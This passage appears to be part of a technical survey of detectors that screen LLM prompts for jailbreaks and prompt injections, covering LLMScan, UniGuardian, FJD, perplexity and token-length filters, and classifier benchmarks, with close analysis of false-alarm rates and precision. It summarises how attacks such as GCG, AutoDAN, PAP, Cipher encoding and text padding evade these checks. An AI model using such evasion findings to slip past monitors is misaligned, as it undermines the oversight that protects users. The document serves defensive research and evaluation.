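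## Screening prompts sent to large language models

A classifier gives one probability for the category it chose, and the detectors described so far mostly explain or perturb that number. A large language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token has its own probability, which depends on everything before it. To attribute the reply to words in the prompt, a researcher must first decide whether to measure the first token, the whole reply, or something inside the model.

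Prompts can also be much longer than film reviews, because they may include the developer's standing instructions, earlier conversation and pasted documents. Each masked copy that a detector such as GPS makes requires another pass through a much larger model.

Screening tools look for two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to override a model's instructions, whether typed by a user or contained in a web page or document that the model reads.

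### LLMScan and the effect of each token

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSCAN*, avoid having to choose an output by measuring the model's attention weights. Their detector replaces each token of the prompt with a dash, one at a time, and records how far the attention scores move:

$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \|A - A_{(i)}\|$$

$A$ holds the attention scores for the original prompt and $A_{(i)}$ those for the copy without token $i$. To save time, LLMScan uses only three attention heads in each of three layers. It reduces the token effects to five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided the effects are) and kurtosis (how much they lie at the extremes). Like ML-LOO, it therefore measures dispersion, not explanation instability.

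A second part of the detector skips each layer of the model in turn and records the change in the logit of the first output token. The detector uses labelled examples to train one small neural network on the token statistics and another on the layer effects, then averages their log probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, against three jailbreak methods. GCG adds a string of near-gibberish to a request, AutoDAN wraps the request in a long readable text, and PAP rewrites it as an attempt at persuasion. LLMScan's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 and its accuracy between 95 and 100 percent. The token effects alone did nearly as well on GCG, with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, but ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 on PAP, whose prompts contain no near-gibberish string.

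These figures are weak evidence about false alarms, because the "non-adversarial" prompts in the published examples are plain harmful requests, such as one for a tutorial on making counterfeit goods. The test therefore compares disguised harmful requests with undisguised ones, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two groups of responses as jailbreaks and refusals. A detector could do well on this test by recognising when the model is about to comply, or on AutoDAN by recognising long prompts. Either shortcut would flag legitimate users, because the model also complies with ordinary questions about cooking, and an ordinary pasted report is also long.

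LLMScan's other tests, for lies, toxic replies and hidden triggers, use trivia questions, arithmetic problems, statements about social norms and additional harmful requests. The published examples contain no code, tables, logs, encoded strings or languages other than English. The false positive rate is unmeasured on prompts containing these, and on everyday prompts in the jailbreak test.

The method needs one pass for the original prompt, one for each token and one for each layer. A 500-token prompt to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, therefore takes 533 passes, although each can stop at the first output token.

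### UniGuardian and the search for a trigger

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that many attacks depend on a trigger, a few words the attack needs to work. The trigger could be an injected instruction, a misleading tag, or a secret word that an attacker taught the model to obey during training (a backdoor). If a prompt contains a trigger, masking part of the trigger should change the model's behavior much more than masking other words.

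UniGuardian makes twice as many masked copies as the prompt has words. Each copy hides a random group of words, whose size is the prompt's length raised to the power 0.3, or about four words in a 100-word prompt. The detector then compares the logits for each token of the model's original reply with and without the masking:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2$$

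$L_{i,j}$ holds the logits for reply token $j$ given masked copy $i$, $L_{b,j}$ holds the logits given the full prompt, $k$ is the length of the reply, and $\sigma$ maps each logit to the range from 0 to 1. $S_i$ measures prediction sensitivity over the whole reply. UniGuardian converts the $S_i$ values to z-scores, which give each value's distance from the average in standard deviations, and uses the highest as the suspicion score. Like ML-LOO's score, this one measures dispersion.

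The copies run side by side while the model writes its reply, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. For a 200-word prompt, the model processes 401 versions instead of one.

The evidence comes from four models, from the 3-billion-parameter Phi 3.5 to Llama 3.1 70B. Lin and colleagues excluded failed attacks and balanced the test sets between attacked and clean prompts.

| Attack | AUC | Clean prompts |
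|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.75 to 0.90 | film reviews, text messages, open questions, two public prompt collections |
| Backdoor | 0.94 to 1.00 | film reviews, text messages, open questions |
| Misleading tag, such as "#Disappointed" | 0.75 to 0.81 | film reviews, short texts expressing joy or sadness |

UniGuardian does best on backdoors, which train the model to depend on a trigger. Lin and colleagues report no false positive rates, but an AUC of 0.80 is consistent with many false alarms. If the scores of clean and attacked prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch about a third of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

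The weak point is Lin and colleagues' assumption that removing any small group of words from a clean prompt has about the same effect as removing any other. That may hold for a long review, where many words carry the same sentiment, but it fails for "What is the capital of France?" Masking "France" changes the answer completely while masking "the" changes nothing, so "France" behaves like a trigger. The same problem arises when a request depends on one function name in a page of code or one error number in a log.

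A fixed threshold may also flag long clean prompts more often than short ones, because longer prompts have more copies and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest z-score would average about 1.9 for the 20 copies of a ten-word prompt and 3.2 for the 1,000 copies of a 500-word prompt. The detector's scale must differ from an ordinary z-score, since some backdoored prompts scored above 4,000, and an ordinary z-score that high would take at least 16 million copies. The highest score still tends to rise with the number of copies on any scale.

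The clean sets are mostly short English prose. The text messages probably include some misspellings and abbreviations, though Lin and colleagues give no separate result for them. They say that other languages are untested, and they describe no test on code, tables, logs or encoded strings, so the false positive rate on all of these is unmeasured.

### Reading the first token's probability

Masking hundreds of copies is expensive, and Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, try to do without it. They noticed that models tend to be less sure of the first token of their reply when the prompt is a jailbreak. Their method, FJD, puts a short affirmative instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of the prompt and reads the probability of the most likely first token:

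$$P = \max_w\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_1(a \oplus x)/\tau\big)_w$$

Here $a \oplus x$ is the instruction followed by the prompt, $f_1$ gives the logits for the first reply token, and softmax turns them into probabilities over all possible tokens $w$. FJD flags the prompt if $P$ is below a threshold. The temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities, which helps when a model is almost certain about everything. It can also change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. With logits of (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8), the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2.

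The instruction matters more than the temperature. On Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot model, the first token's probability without an instruction had an AUC of 0.05 against AutoDAN, so the attacks made the model more confident. This reversal is like PASA's on photographs. Adding the instruction raised the AUC to 0.94.

Chen and colleagues tested six models against a range of attacks, and the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.99 in the four main tests. The benign prompts came from a collection of conversations between people and GPT-4, a set of reasoning problems, and a benchmark of language understanding. The table shows the results for AutoDAN and Cipher, which uses encoded text.

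| Model | AutoDAN caught | Benign flagged | Cipher caught | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 13% | 98% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 10% | 99% | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68% | 23% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 12% | 99% | 14% |
| Guanaco 7B | 82% | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Guanaco 13B | 87% | 44% | 84% | 28% |

The false positive rate for one model differs between the two attacks, although the benign prompts come from the same collections. This suggests that Chen and colleagues set the threshold separately for each attack. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one threshold for all of them, so catching the same share of attacks in practice could mean a higher false positive rate.

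FJD flags prompts without using attribution, but Chen and colleagues used attribution to investigate why it works. They computed gradient-based saliency scores on Vicuna 7B and added up the share belonging to the affirmative instruction. The instruction contributed more to the first token of the reply when the prompt was benign than when it was a jailbreak, and the gap was smaller over the first five or ten tokens. They conclude that jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the instruction.

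Prompt length could explain part of this gap. Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share by $\sqrt{(m+q)/m}$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the instruction and $q$ the number in the prompt. If every token had the same saliency, the share would be $m/(m+q)$ and the corrected share $\sqrt{m/(m+q)}$, which still falls as the prompt grows. A six-token instruction would score 0.41 before a 30-token question and 0.10 before a 600-token document. AutoDAN's prompts are long, so some of the gap would appear even with equal saliency, and a long pasted log would lower the score in the same way.

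Chen and colleagues also suggest two other causes of low confidence. Safety training may keep the probability of a refusal high, so that the first token's probability is split between two kinds of reply. Or jailbreaks may be unlike anything in the training data. If the second explanation is right, unusual benign prompts should lower the model's confidence as well, but Chen and colleagues report no separate false positive rates for code, tables, logs, encoded strings, misspellings or other languages.

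FJD adds almost no computing time. A test that took 394 seconds without it took 396 seconds with it. The same test took 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, a defence that alters 10 percent of the characters in each of ten copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Chen and colleagues assume that SmoothLLM has a false positive rate of zero because it changes prompts instead of blocking them. But it still degrades replies to benign prompts, which were less similar to the originals than FJD's were (0.68 against 0.74). The effect would probably be worse for code than for prose, since changing one character in ten would break most programs.

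FJD takes little compute but is weak against adaptive attacks. When the attacker knew both the model and the detector, FJD's AUC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48, no better than guessing.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filtering is older and simpler than these methods, and its false alarms are better documented. A filter of this kind flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

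$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. The strings that GCG adds to a prompt have very high perplexity because almost nobody writes such strings.

One rare word can have a similar effect in a short prompt. If the model assigns each token in a ten-token prompt a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Replacing one of them with a token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, such as part of an unusual surname, raises the perplexity to 8.7. In a 100-token prompt, the same replacement raises it only to 4.3. According to *PAPILLON* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas added prompt length to their 2023 filter because many ordinary prompts with high perplexity are short, while jailbreaks tend to be long.

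Chen and colleagues ran a perplexity filter alongside FJD, with benign prompts from the same collections. The ranges cover their six models.

| Attack | AUC | Attacks caught | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (near-gibberish) | 0.96 to 0.99 | 95 to 99% | 4 to 7% |
| AutoDAN (readable text) | 0.70 to 0.82 | 78 to 94% | 30 to 43% |
| Cipher (fixed format with examples) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 to 5% | 97 to 100% |

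The filter's false positive rate depends on the attack it has to catch. Gibberish stands out enough that the threshold can be set above most ordinary prompts. Catching readable attacks requires a lower threshold, at which the filter flags about a third of ordinary prompts. Cipher's prompts were more predictable than the benign ones, so the filter flagged almost every benign prompt and almost no attacks. Lin and colleagues found the same reversal with a related filter that looks for the most surprising word. Its AUC on prompt injections was between 0.19 and 0.33.

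A more recent audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds. Such a filter can therefore miss fluent attacks while still flagging clumsy or unusual benign prompts.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) replaces perplexity with a measure that takes less computation, the average number of characters per token. Encoded text breaks into many short tokens, as the previous section explained. One 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters each. After a cipher shifts every letter by three places, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters each. The filter flags any prompt whose average is below a threshold of about 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the tokeniser.

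The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including Base64, reversed text and leetspeak. Overall accuracy was 99.7 to 99.9 percent. Even if every error had been a false alarm, the filter would have flagged only about 2 percent of the original prompts. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the original prompts from the encoded ones.

However, the filter mistook ordinary Chinese and Arabic writing for encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore added GPT-2's tokeniser, which was trained mainly on English and splits a Chinese character into several fragments. Decoding those fragments one by one gives more characters than the original text contained. This does not happen with Latin letters, so the filter can use the difference to recognise and exempt the other scripts.

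That correction solves the problem of scripts, but the test still counts all encoded text as hostile. It would therefore flag a developer's request to decode a Base64 string from a configuration file. Zychlinski and Kainan do not separately report how often the filter flags benign code, tables, logs or misspelled text.

### Current benchmarks of over-flagging

Many tools now used to screen prompts are classifiers trained on attacks and harmless prompts. They don't perturb the prompt or compute attributions, but researchers have measured their false alarms far more thoroughly than those of methods that do.

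Early results were poor. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard at its default threshold and found that it caught 22.8 percent of attacks and flagged 2.9 percent of benign prompts. *GuardNet* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that some detectors classified 5 to 35 percent of benign prompts correctly.

General safety models have improved on NotInject, a widely used test consisting of harmless prompts that contain words common in prompt injections. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 3.5 percent of those with three, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8 percent and 10.6 percent, respectively.

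Results are less favourable on a harder test. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, collected 1,472 harmless English prompts on subjects such as security, system prompts and model behavior. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. In a separate test, they placed harmless prompts of this kind inside JSON (a common data format) as a value, surrounded them with padding text, or added an opening that looks like a system prompt.

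| Detector | F1 on a standard test | Security-related benign prompts flagged | Reformatted benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained by Shire and Kim | 0.99 | 38% | 81% |
| DistilBERT, trained by Shire and Kim | 0.98 | 47% | 78% |
| Word-frequency model, trained by Shire and Kim | 0.97 | 41% | 79% |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.54 | 15% | 33% |
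| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.57 | 18% | 22% |

These are stress tests, and a company's ordinary traffic would produce far fewer alarms. The DeBERTa detector flagged only 1.2 percent of the benign prompts in the standard test. But every detector raised more false alarms on the reformatted prompts than on the plain ones, which matters to anyone who sends a model structured data. The two detectors that look best in the last column also missed more than half of the injections.

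Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to 32 percent of the harmless security prompts and at most 0.1 to 63 percent. Few were in between, where a different threshold could have corrected the result. Even at the best threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa flagged 23 percent of the prompts from public collections. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim wrote themselves, but not on those from the public collections.

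Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors react to vocabulary and layout more than to intent. Results from hand-written keyword rules support this, since the rules caught only 3.5 percent of attacks in the standard test and flagged 23 percent of the harmless security prompts. Attributions of the detectors' decisions could test the idea directly, but Shire and Kim did not compute any.

Their results by subject suggest that false alarms do not always come from a text being unusual. On 250 benign texts from each field, the DistilBERT detector flagged 2.9 percent of code samples and the word-frequency model 0.4 percent. Both flagged about 25 percent of legal texts, though DistilBERT's figure varied widely between training runs. Code may look stranger to most readers, but legal writing may resemble injected instructions because it is full of formal commands and conditions. *Securing AI Agents Against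 Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found a similar pattern in documents that a system retrieves for a model to read. Its combined defence flagged 5.7 percent of benign documents, mostly those with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

The PIDS-Bench figures cover code and JSON. The benchmark includes leetspeak, lookalike letters and invisible characters only in its attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a detector flags a harmless message written that way. Shire and Kim restrict the benchmark to English and report no separate results for tables, server logs or ordinary typing errors. The seven detectors' false positive rates on such prompts are unmeasured.

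## Attacks caught against legitimate inputs flagged

PASA, a detector that measures how noise changes a model's output and attribution, caught 82.2 percent of C&W attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On a CIFAR-10 VGG network, it caught 6.8 percent at the same false positive rate. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were attacks, PASA would flag 999 of the 99,900 benign inputs on either network. On the ResNet it would also flag about 82 attacks, so about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. On the VGG network it would flag about 7 attacks, and fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

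### How rare attacks dilute the alarms

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, precision is close to $\pi$ times the ratio of TPR to FPR. The table applies the formula to several published results, with 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs.

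| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASA, CIFAR-10 ResNet, C&W | 82 | 999 | 7.6% |
| PASA, CIFAR-10 VGG, C&W | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |
| Sharpness of the loss, news items, TextFooler | 95 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| Sharpness of the loss, short film reviews, TextFooler | 95 | 29,970 | 0.3% |
| TextDefense, Amazon reviews | 96 | 11,988 | 0.8% |
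| FJD, Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 93 | 12,987 | 0.7% |

On the VGG network, FJD catches about 14 times as many attacks as PASA but also flags 13 times as many benign inputs, so the two have the same precision.

Catching more attacks does little to improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 at a false positive rate of 1 percent would still have a precision of only 9 percent. For half of PASA's alarms on the ResNet to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent. PASA's test used 1,000 benign images at a time, too few to confirm that rate because they would produce less than one false alarm on average.

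PASA's precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, puts malicious queries at roughly 8 percent of real traffic. At that rate, PASA's precision would be 88 percent on the ResNet and 37 percent on the VGG network. Inputs altered to fool a model are probably much rarer, since many malicious queries are plain harmful requests.

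The problem rarely shows up in testing because test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and have come under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77 percent of attacks and flagged 19 percent of harmless sessions. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every correct one. If 0.1 percent were attacks, only 0.4 percent of its alerts would be correct. Its AUC would be the same in both cases because AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

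Adding the two error rates together is also misleading. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for screening prompts, states the defender's goal as minimising the sum of the jailbreak success rate and the false positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, one percentage point of the jailbreak success rate is one attack, while one point of the false positive rate is 999 legitimate inputs.

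### How an average hides unusual inputs

Suppose, again as an assumption, that 5 percent of benign traffic is unusual and that a detector flags 20 percent of it, but only 1 percent of the rest. The overall false positive rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0195$$

or 1.95 percent, which looks tolerable. Among the 99,900 benign inputs, the detector would flag 999 of the 4,995 unusual ones and 949 of the 94,905 ordinary ones. Unusual inputs would therefore make up about half of the false alarms, and each would be 20 times as likely as an ordinary one to set off the detector. If the detector caught 82 attacks, the share of real alarms would fall from 8 to 4 percent.

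A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still flag a large share of a small group's legitimate inputs. If a group makes up a share $s$ of benign traffic and the overall false positive rate is $r$, the group's own rate can be as high as $r/s$. A detector with an overall rate of 1 percent could flag 20 percent of the inputs from a group that makes up 5 percent of benign traffic, or every input from a group that makes up 1 percent.

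False positive rates can differ widely between types of benign text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Their false positive rate averaged 6.8 percent, but it was 0.4 percent on one collection of instructions and general questions and 17.4 percent on emails from the energy company Enron. The emails made up about a quarter of the benign prompts but produced 63 percent of the false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of the hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that the benchmark includes as difficult cases. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision could therefore be anywhere from 3.9 to 11.7 percent, depending on the mix of ordinary sessions and hard negatives.

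### Who bears the false alarms

Detectors based on instability probably raise false alarms most often for people who write in languages that are rare in the tokeniser's training text, make typing errors, or paste in code and logs. Their text tends to break into more tokens, and typing errors alone can change an attribution. A language can be rare in the training text and still have many speakers, such as Bengali, which has hundreds of millions.

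This remains an inference, because no published test reports how often an attribution-based detector flags these groups, and other kinds of detector do not always follow the pattern. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how signs of harmful intent develop through a model's layers. It flagged none of the benign code and mathematics prompts but 3 to 6 percent of those in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detectors flagged legal writing far more often than code. An owner therefore can't tell which users a detector will wrongly flag just by looking at their text.

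Flagging an input by default when a check gives no verdict can add to the false alarms. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages between AI agents running an energy network, treats any message it can't parse as suspicious. A badly formatted table could trigger such a rule whatever its content. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor that asks a language model to judge an agent's actions and raises an alert if the model refuses to answer. Leaving out the refusals lowered one version's false positive rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent.

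### What the benign test sets leave out

The main published tests can't show how often detectors flag unusual but legitimate inputs, because they take their benign samples from the same benchmark as their attacks. Bhusal and colleagues did this for PASA, and also left out every image that the network misclassified. Tuck and Verma did it for GPS, the detector that masks words. The false positive rates from these tests, where they can be worked out, are for tidy, familiar inputs.

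Bhusal and colleagues call it "highly unlikely" that a detector will have the same false positive rate on test data as on the data used to set its threshold, and they were comparing two samples from one collection. Fomin tested a classifier on a collection it had not been trained on. The classifier flagged about 0.8 percent of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4 percent when Fomin left the whole collection out of training. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, but that can't explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

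Fomin's explanation is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise the source of a text. Many of the 18 datasets were entirely benign or entirely malicious, so any clue to the source also revealed the label. A separate model identified a prompt's source from its internal features 96.6 percent of the time. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the samples and removing the directions that identify the source, failed to close the gap.

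GPS could learn such shortcuts too, since it trains on labelled attacks. PASA sets its thresholds on benign inputs alone, so it can't learn to tell sources apart this way, but its thresholds still reflect only the sources its owner sampled. Abbasi and colleagues saw thresholds fail in a similar way. One detector's false positive rate rose from 12–32 percent to 50–72 percent in subject areas where all the tools were new to it. The missing tool names in effect added a constant to every score, which pushed harmless sessions towards the attack side.

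### Cleaning the text first

A spelling corrector, or a step that fixes spacing and capitalization, can make unusual text look more like the text used to set the thresholds. Restoring a missing capital can turn several tokens back into one. Cleaning can also undo attacks that edit characters, but it leaves word-swap attacks unchanged because they use correctly spelled words.

Cleaning an input loses some of the user's meaning. A corrector can't reliably tell a mistake from a variable name, a drug name, a surname or a dialect spelling, and the spacing in a log may separate its columns. The owner also has to decide which version the model gets. If only the detector gets the cleaned copy, an attack made of misspellings still reaches the model, but the corrector has removed the evidence the detector needs. If both get it, the model may answer a question the user didn't ask.

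For inputs in other languages, the cleaning step could be translation. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that translating inputs reduces the gaps between languages that arise when a system acts only above a fixed confidence level. For a detector, though, a fluent translation might also remove the odd wording that reveals an attack.

### Subtracting the variation between repeat runs

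Another remedy subtracts the variation between repeat runs from the variation between perturbed copies. This removes the randomness of LIME or Kernel SHAP, but it doesn't help with leave-one-out or tokenisation effects, which are the same in every run.

The subtraction also needs many runs. Suppose that a word's score has a variance of 0.04 across ten repeat explanations of a benign text and 0.05 across ten perturbed copies (invented figures). If the scores follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 47 percent of its value. The difference of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is still about 0.009, and at LIME's default of 5,000 model calls per explanation, those runs take a million calls. Pooling the variances of all the words would help, but a short message has few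 words to pool, and short messages with one odd word are among the most likely false alarms.

### Separate thresholds for each type of input

An owner can instead set a threshold for each type of input, using benign examples of that type. *GridAnchor* does this for six classes of claim. With $n$ benign calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in a class, a new input with score $s$ gets the value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

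which is small when few benign examples score as high. A detector that flags inputs with $p \le \alpha$ has a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ in that class, provided that new benign inputs resemble the calibration examples closely enough that they could have been drawn together.

The smallest value $p$ can take is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector needs at least 99 benign examples of a type before it can flag anything at 1 percent. Even then, the 1 percent limit holds only on average over calibration samples. With exactly 99 examples, there is about a 1 in 7 chance that the sample gives a true rate above 2 percent. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found the same weakness in software that judges from surgical video whether the surgeon has a safe view. Separate calibration removed most of the extra errors on videos about which experts disagreed, but the system still exceeded at least one limit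 in 19 to 32 percent of repeated calibrations. A stricter rule, which certifies each calibrated system, reduced sensitivity further. With one of the two scoring models, it confirmed 6 of 62 adequate videos in time, compared with 11 under separate calibration.

A method can have similar error rates in every language and still be less useful in some of them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* tested a method that returns a set of possible answers to each request, large enough to include the right one at about a target rate. With a separate threshold for each language, the set contained the right answer 91 to 96 percent of the time in every language. But the method narrowed the set to a single answer for 56 percent of English requests and 5 percent of Javanese ones, and the gap in that share between English and the lowest language grew from 30 to 51 points. Similarly, a detector could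 have the same false positive rate in every language but catch far fewer attacks in some of them.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares prompts in several languages with a stored list of English jailbreaks. A single strict threshold kept false positives within the set limit in most settings, but the share of attacks caught fell to between 3.3 and 6.4 percent on one benchmark.

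### The 2026 hybrid defence

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of per-dataset thresholds, though they are not based on attributions. The system protects Llama 3 8B with three methods. The first refuses an input if the entropy of the first reply token is too high, meaning the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The second trains the model to say when it is unsure, and the third removes the dominant direction from the model's internal representation. A small network either picks one method for each input (routing) or blends all three (fusion).

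The table shows the entropy threshold tuned for each dataset and the share of unaltered inputs that the full system refused.

| Dataset | Entropy threshold | Clean inputs refused, routing | Clean inputs refused, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking factual claims | 1.62 | 14.11% | 28.72% |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 1.84 | 22.15% | 11.78% |
| CSQA, commonsense questions | 2.04 | 0.08% | 11.22% |
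| SIQA, social situations | 1.94 | 0.31% | 9.37% |

The thresholds differ by up to 0.42 between ordinary datasets. Attacks that edit characters raised entropy by only 0.12 on average, and synonym swaps raised it by about 0.5. A change of subject can shift the signal more than some attacks do, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each dataset. But separate thresholds did not equalise refusal rates, which ranged from 0.08 to 22.15 percent under routing. Some refusals may be worthwhile, because the unprotected model got about half of the FEVER claims wrong.

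Live traffic, unlike a benchmark, isn't labeled by dataset. Thresholds vary even more for prompt attacks, from 0.67 for one jailbreak collection to 4.60 for a set of prompt injections, so an owner would have to know which kind of attack to expect to choose one. Abouzaid and colleagues also tested questions on aerospace engineering and climate science, subjects outside the training data. The results table lists the share of clean questions refused there as "TBC", so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar subjects is unknown.

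### Attacks that look odd

Raising the detection threshold for unusual-looking text reduces false alarms but also lets through more attacks that look unusual. As an invented example, suppose scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for ordinary benign inputs, 1.5 for unusual benign inputs and 3 for attacks. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs, 20 percent of unusual ones and 75 percent of attacks. Raising the threshold to 3.83 for unusual text cuts its false positive rate to 1 percent, but the detector then catches only 20 percent of attacks that pass for unusual text.

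The loss is smaller if odd formatting raises an attack's score as much as it raises a benign input's. An attack disguised as a log would then score 4.5 on average, and the detector would still catch 75 percent. Nobody has measured which case better describes attribution-based detectors.

Attackers can control some of the cues that detectors use. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text the attacker had planted in each session, and the share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 77 to 3 percent. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still work on the agent. Abouzaid and colleagues' network takes in punctuation density, the share of capital letters and the amount of white space, all of which an attacker can set, but they leave adaptive attacks on the full system to future work. It is safer to group inputs by something the attacker can't choose, such as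 the part of a product that accepts only uploaded logs, though few systems separate their inputs this cleanly.

### Sending flagged inputs to a second check

If an alarm leads to a review instead of a refusal, a false alarm only delays a legitimate input. Bhusal and colleagues note that detection is useful where an alert can bring in a person. If 82 attacks and 999 benign inputs are flagged per 100,000 inputs, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs about 36 hours. In the example with 5 percent unusual traffic, the reviewer needs 68 hours and spends about half of them on unusual inputs, some in languages the reviewer may not read.

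Reviewing flagged inputs also means either holding them, which delays legitimate users, or letting them through and finding attacks only afterwards. In Abbasi and colleagues' set-up, for example, an analyst examines finished sessions. A self-driving car can't wait for a reviewer.

The second check could be a language model that judges whether the input is malicious. Fomin tried four wordings of the judge's instructions. The least sensitive caught 11 percent of injections and flagged 1.4 percent of benign prompts, while the most sensitive caught 93 percent and flagged 18.9 percent. If a judge with the most sensitive wording's rates examined PASA's 1,081 alarms on the ResNet, and its mistakes were unrelated to PASA's, it would flag 76 attacks and 189 benign inputs, so 29 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But the same wording flagged 91.1 percent of the harmless emails in one collection.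 If both checks misjudge the same unusual inputs, the second will clear few of the people the first wrongly flagged.

An owner can also use a stricter threshold for blocking than for review. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used benign examples to calibrate the threshold at which an email screening system acts. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false positive rate fell from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, and the share of malicious emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. With 100 attacks among 100,000 emails, that means missing about 6 more attacks and flagging about 3,200 fewer legitimate emails. The method's guarantee on false positives depends on live emails resembling the calibration examples, which is least likely for unusual ones.

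### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

A direct test would start with a text classifier and eight groups of benign text: ordinary English, English with typing errors, two languages that the tokeniser splits heavily, source code, server logs, tables, and short messages with rare names. With 3,000 texts in each group, a measured rate of 1 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The texts should come from people, not from a program that imitates their mistakes, and each group should draw on at least two sources, one of which is not used to set thresholds. The test should include texts that the classifier gets wrong.

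The researchers would then attack another 500 texts from each group, so that attacked code is compared with benign code. They should report results for successful and failed attacks separately. They would set every threshold on ordinary English at a false positive rate of 1 percent and keep it fixed for all eight groups. They would then repeat the test with each remedy and make several comparisons to find where the false alarms come from.

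| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same string under several token splits | Tokenisation, without any change to the text |
| Random typing errors and an attacker's chosen ones, equal in number | Intent, without a difference in appearance |
| Attribution change, output change and the model's confidence, each used alone | What the explanation adds |
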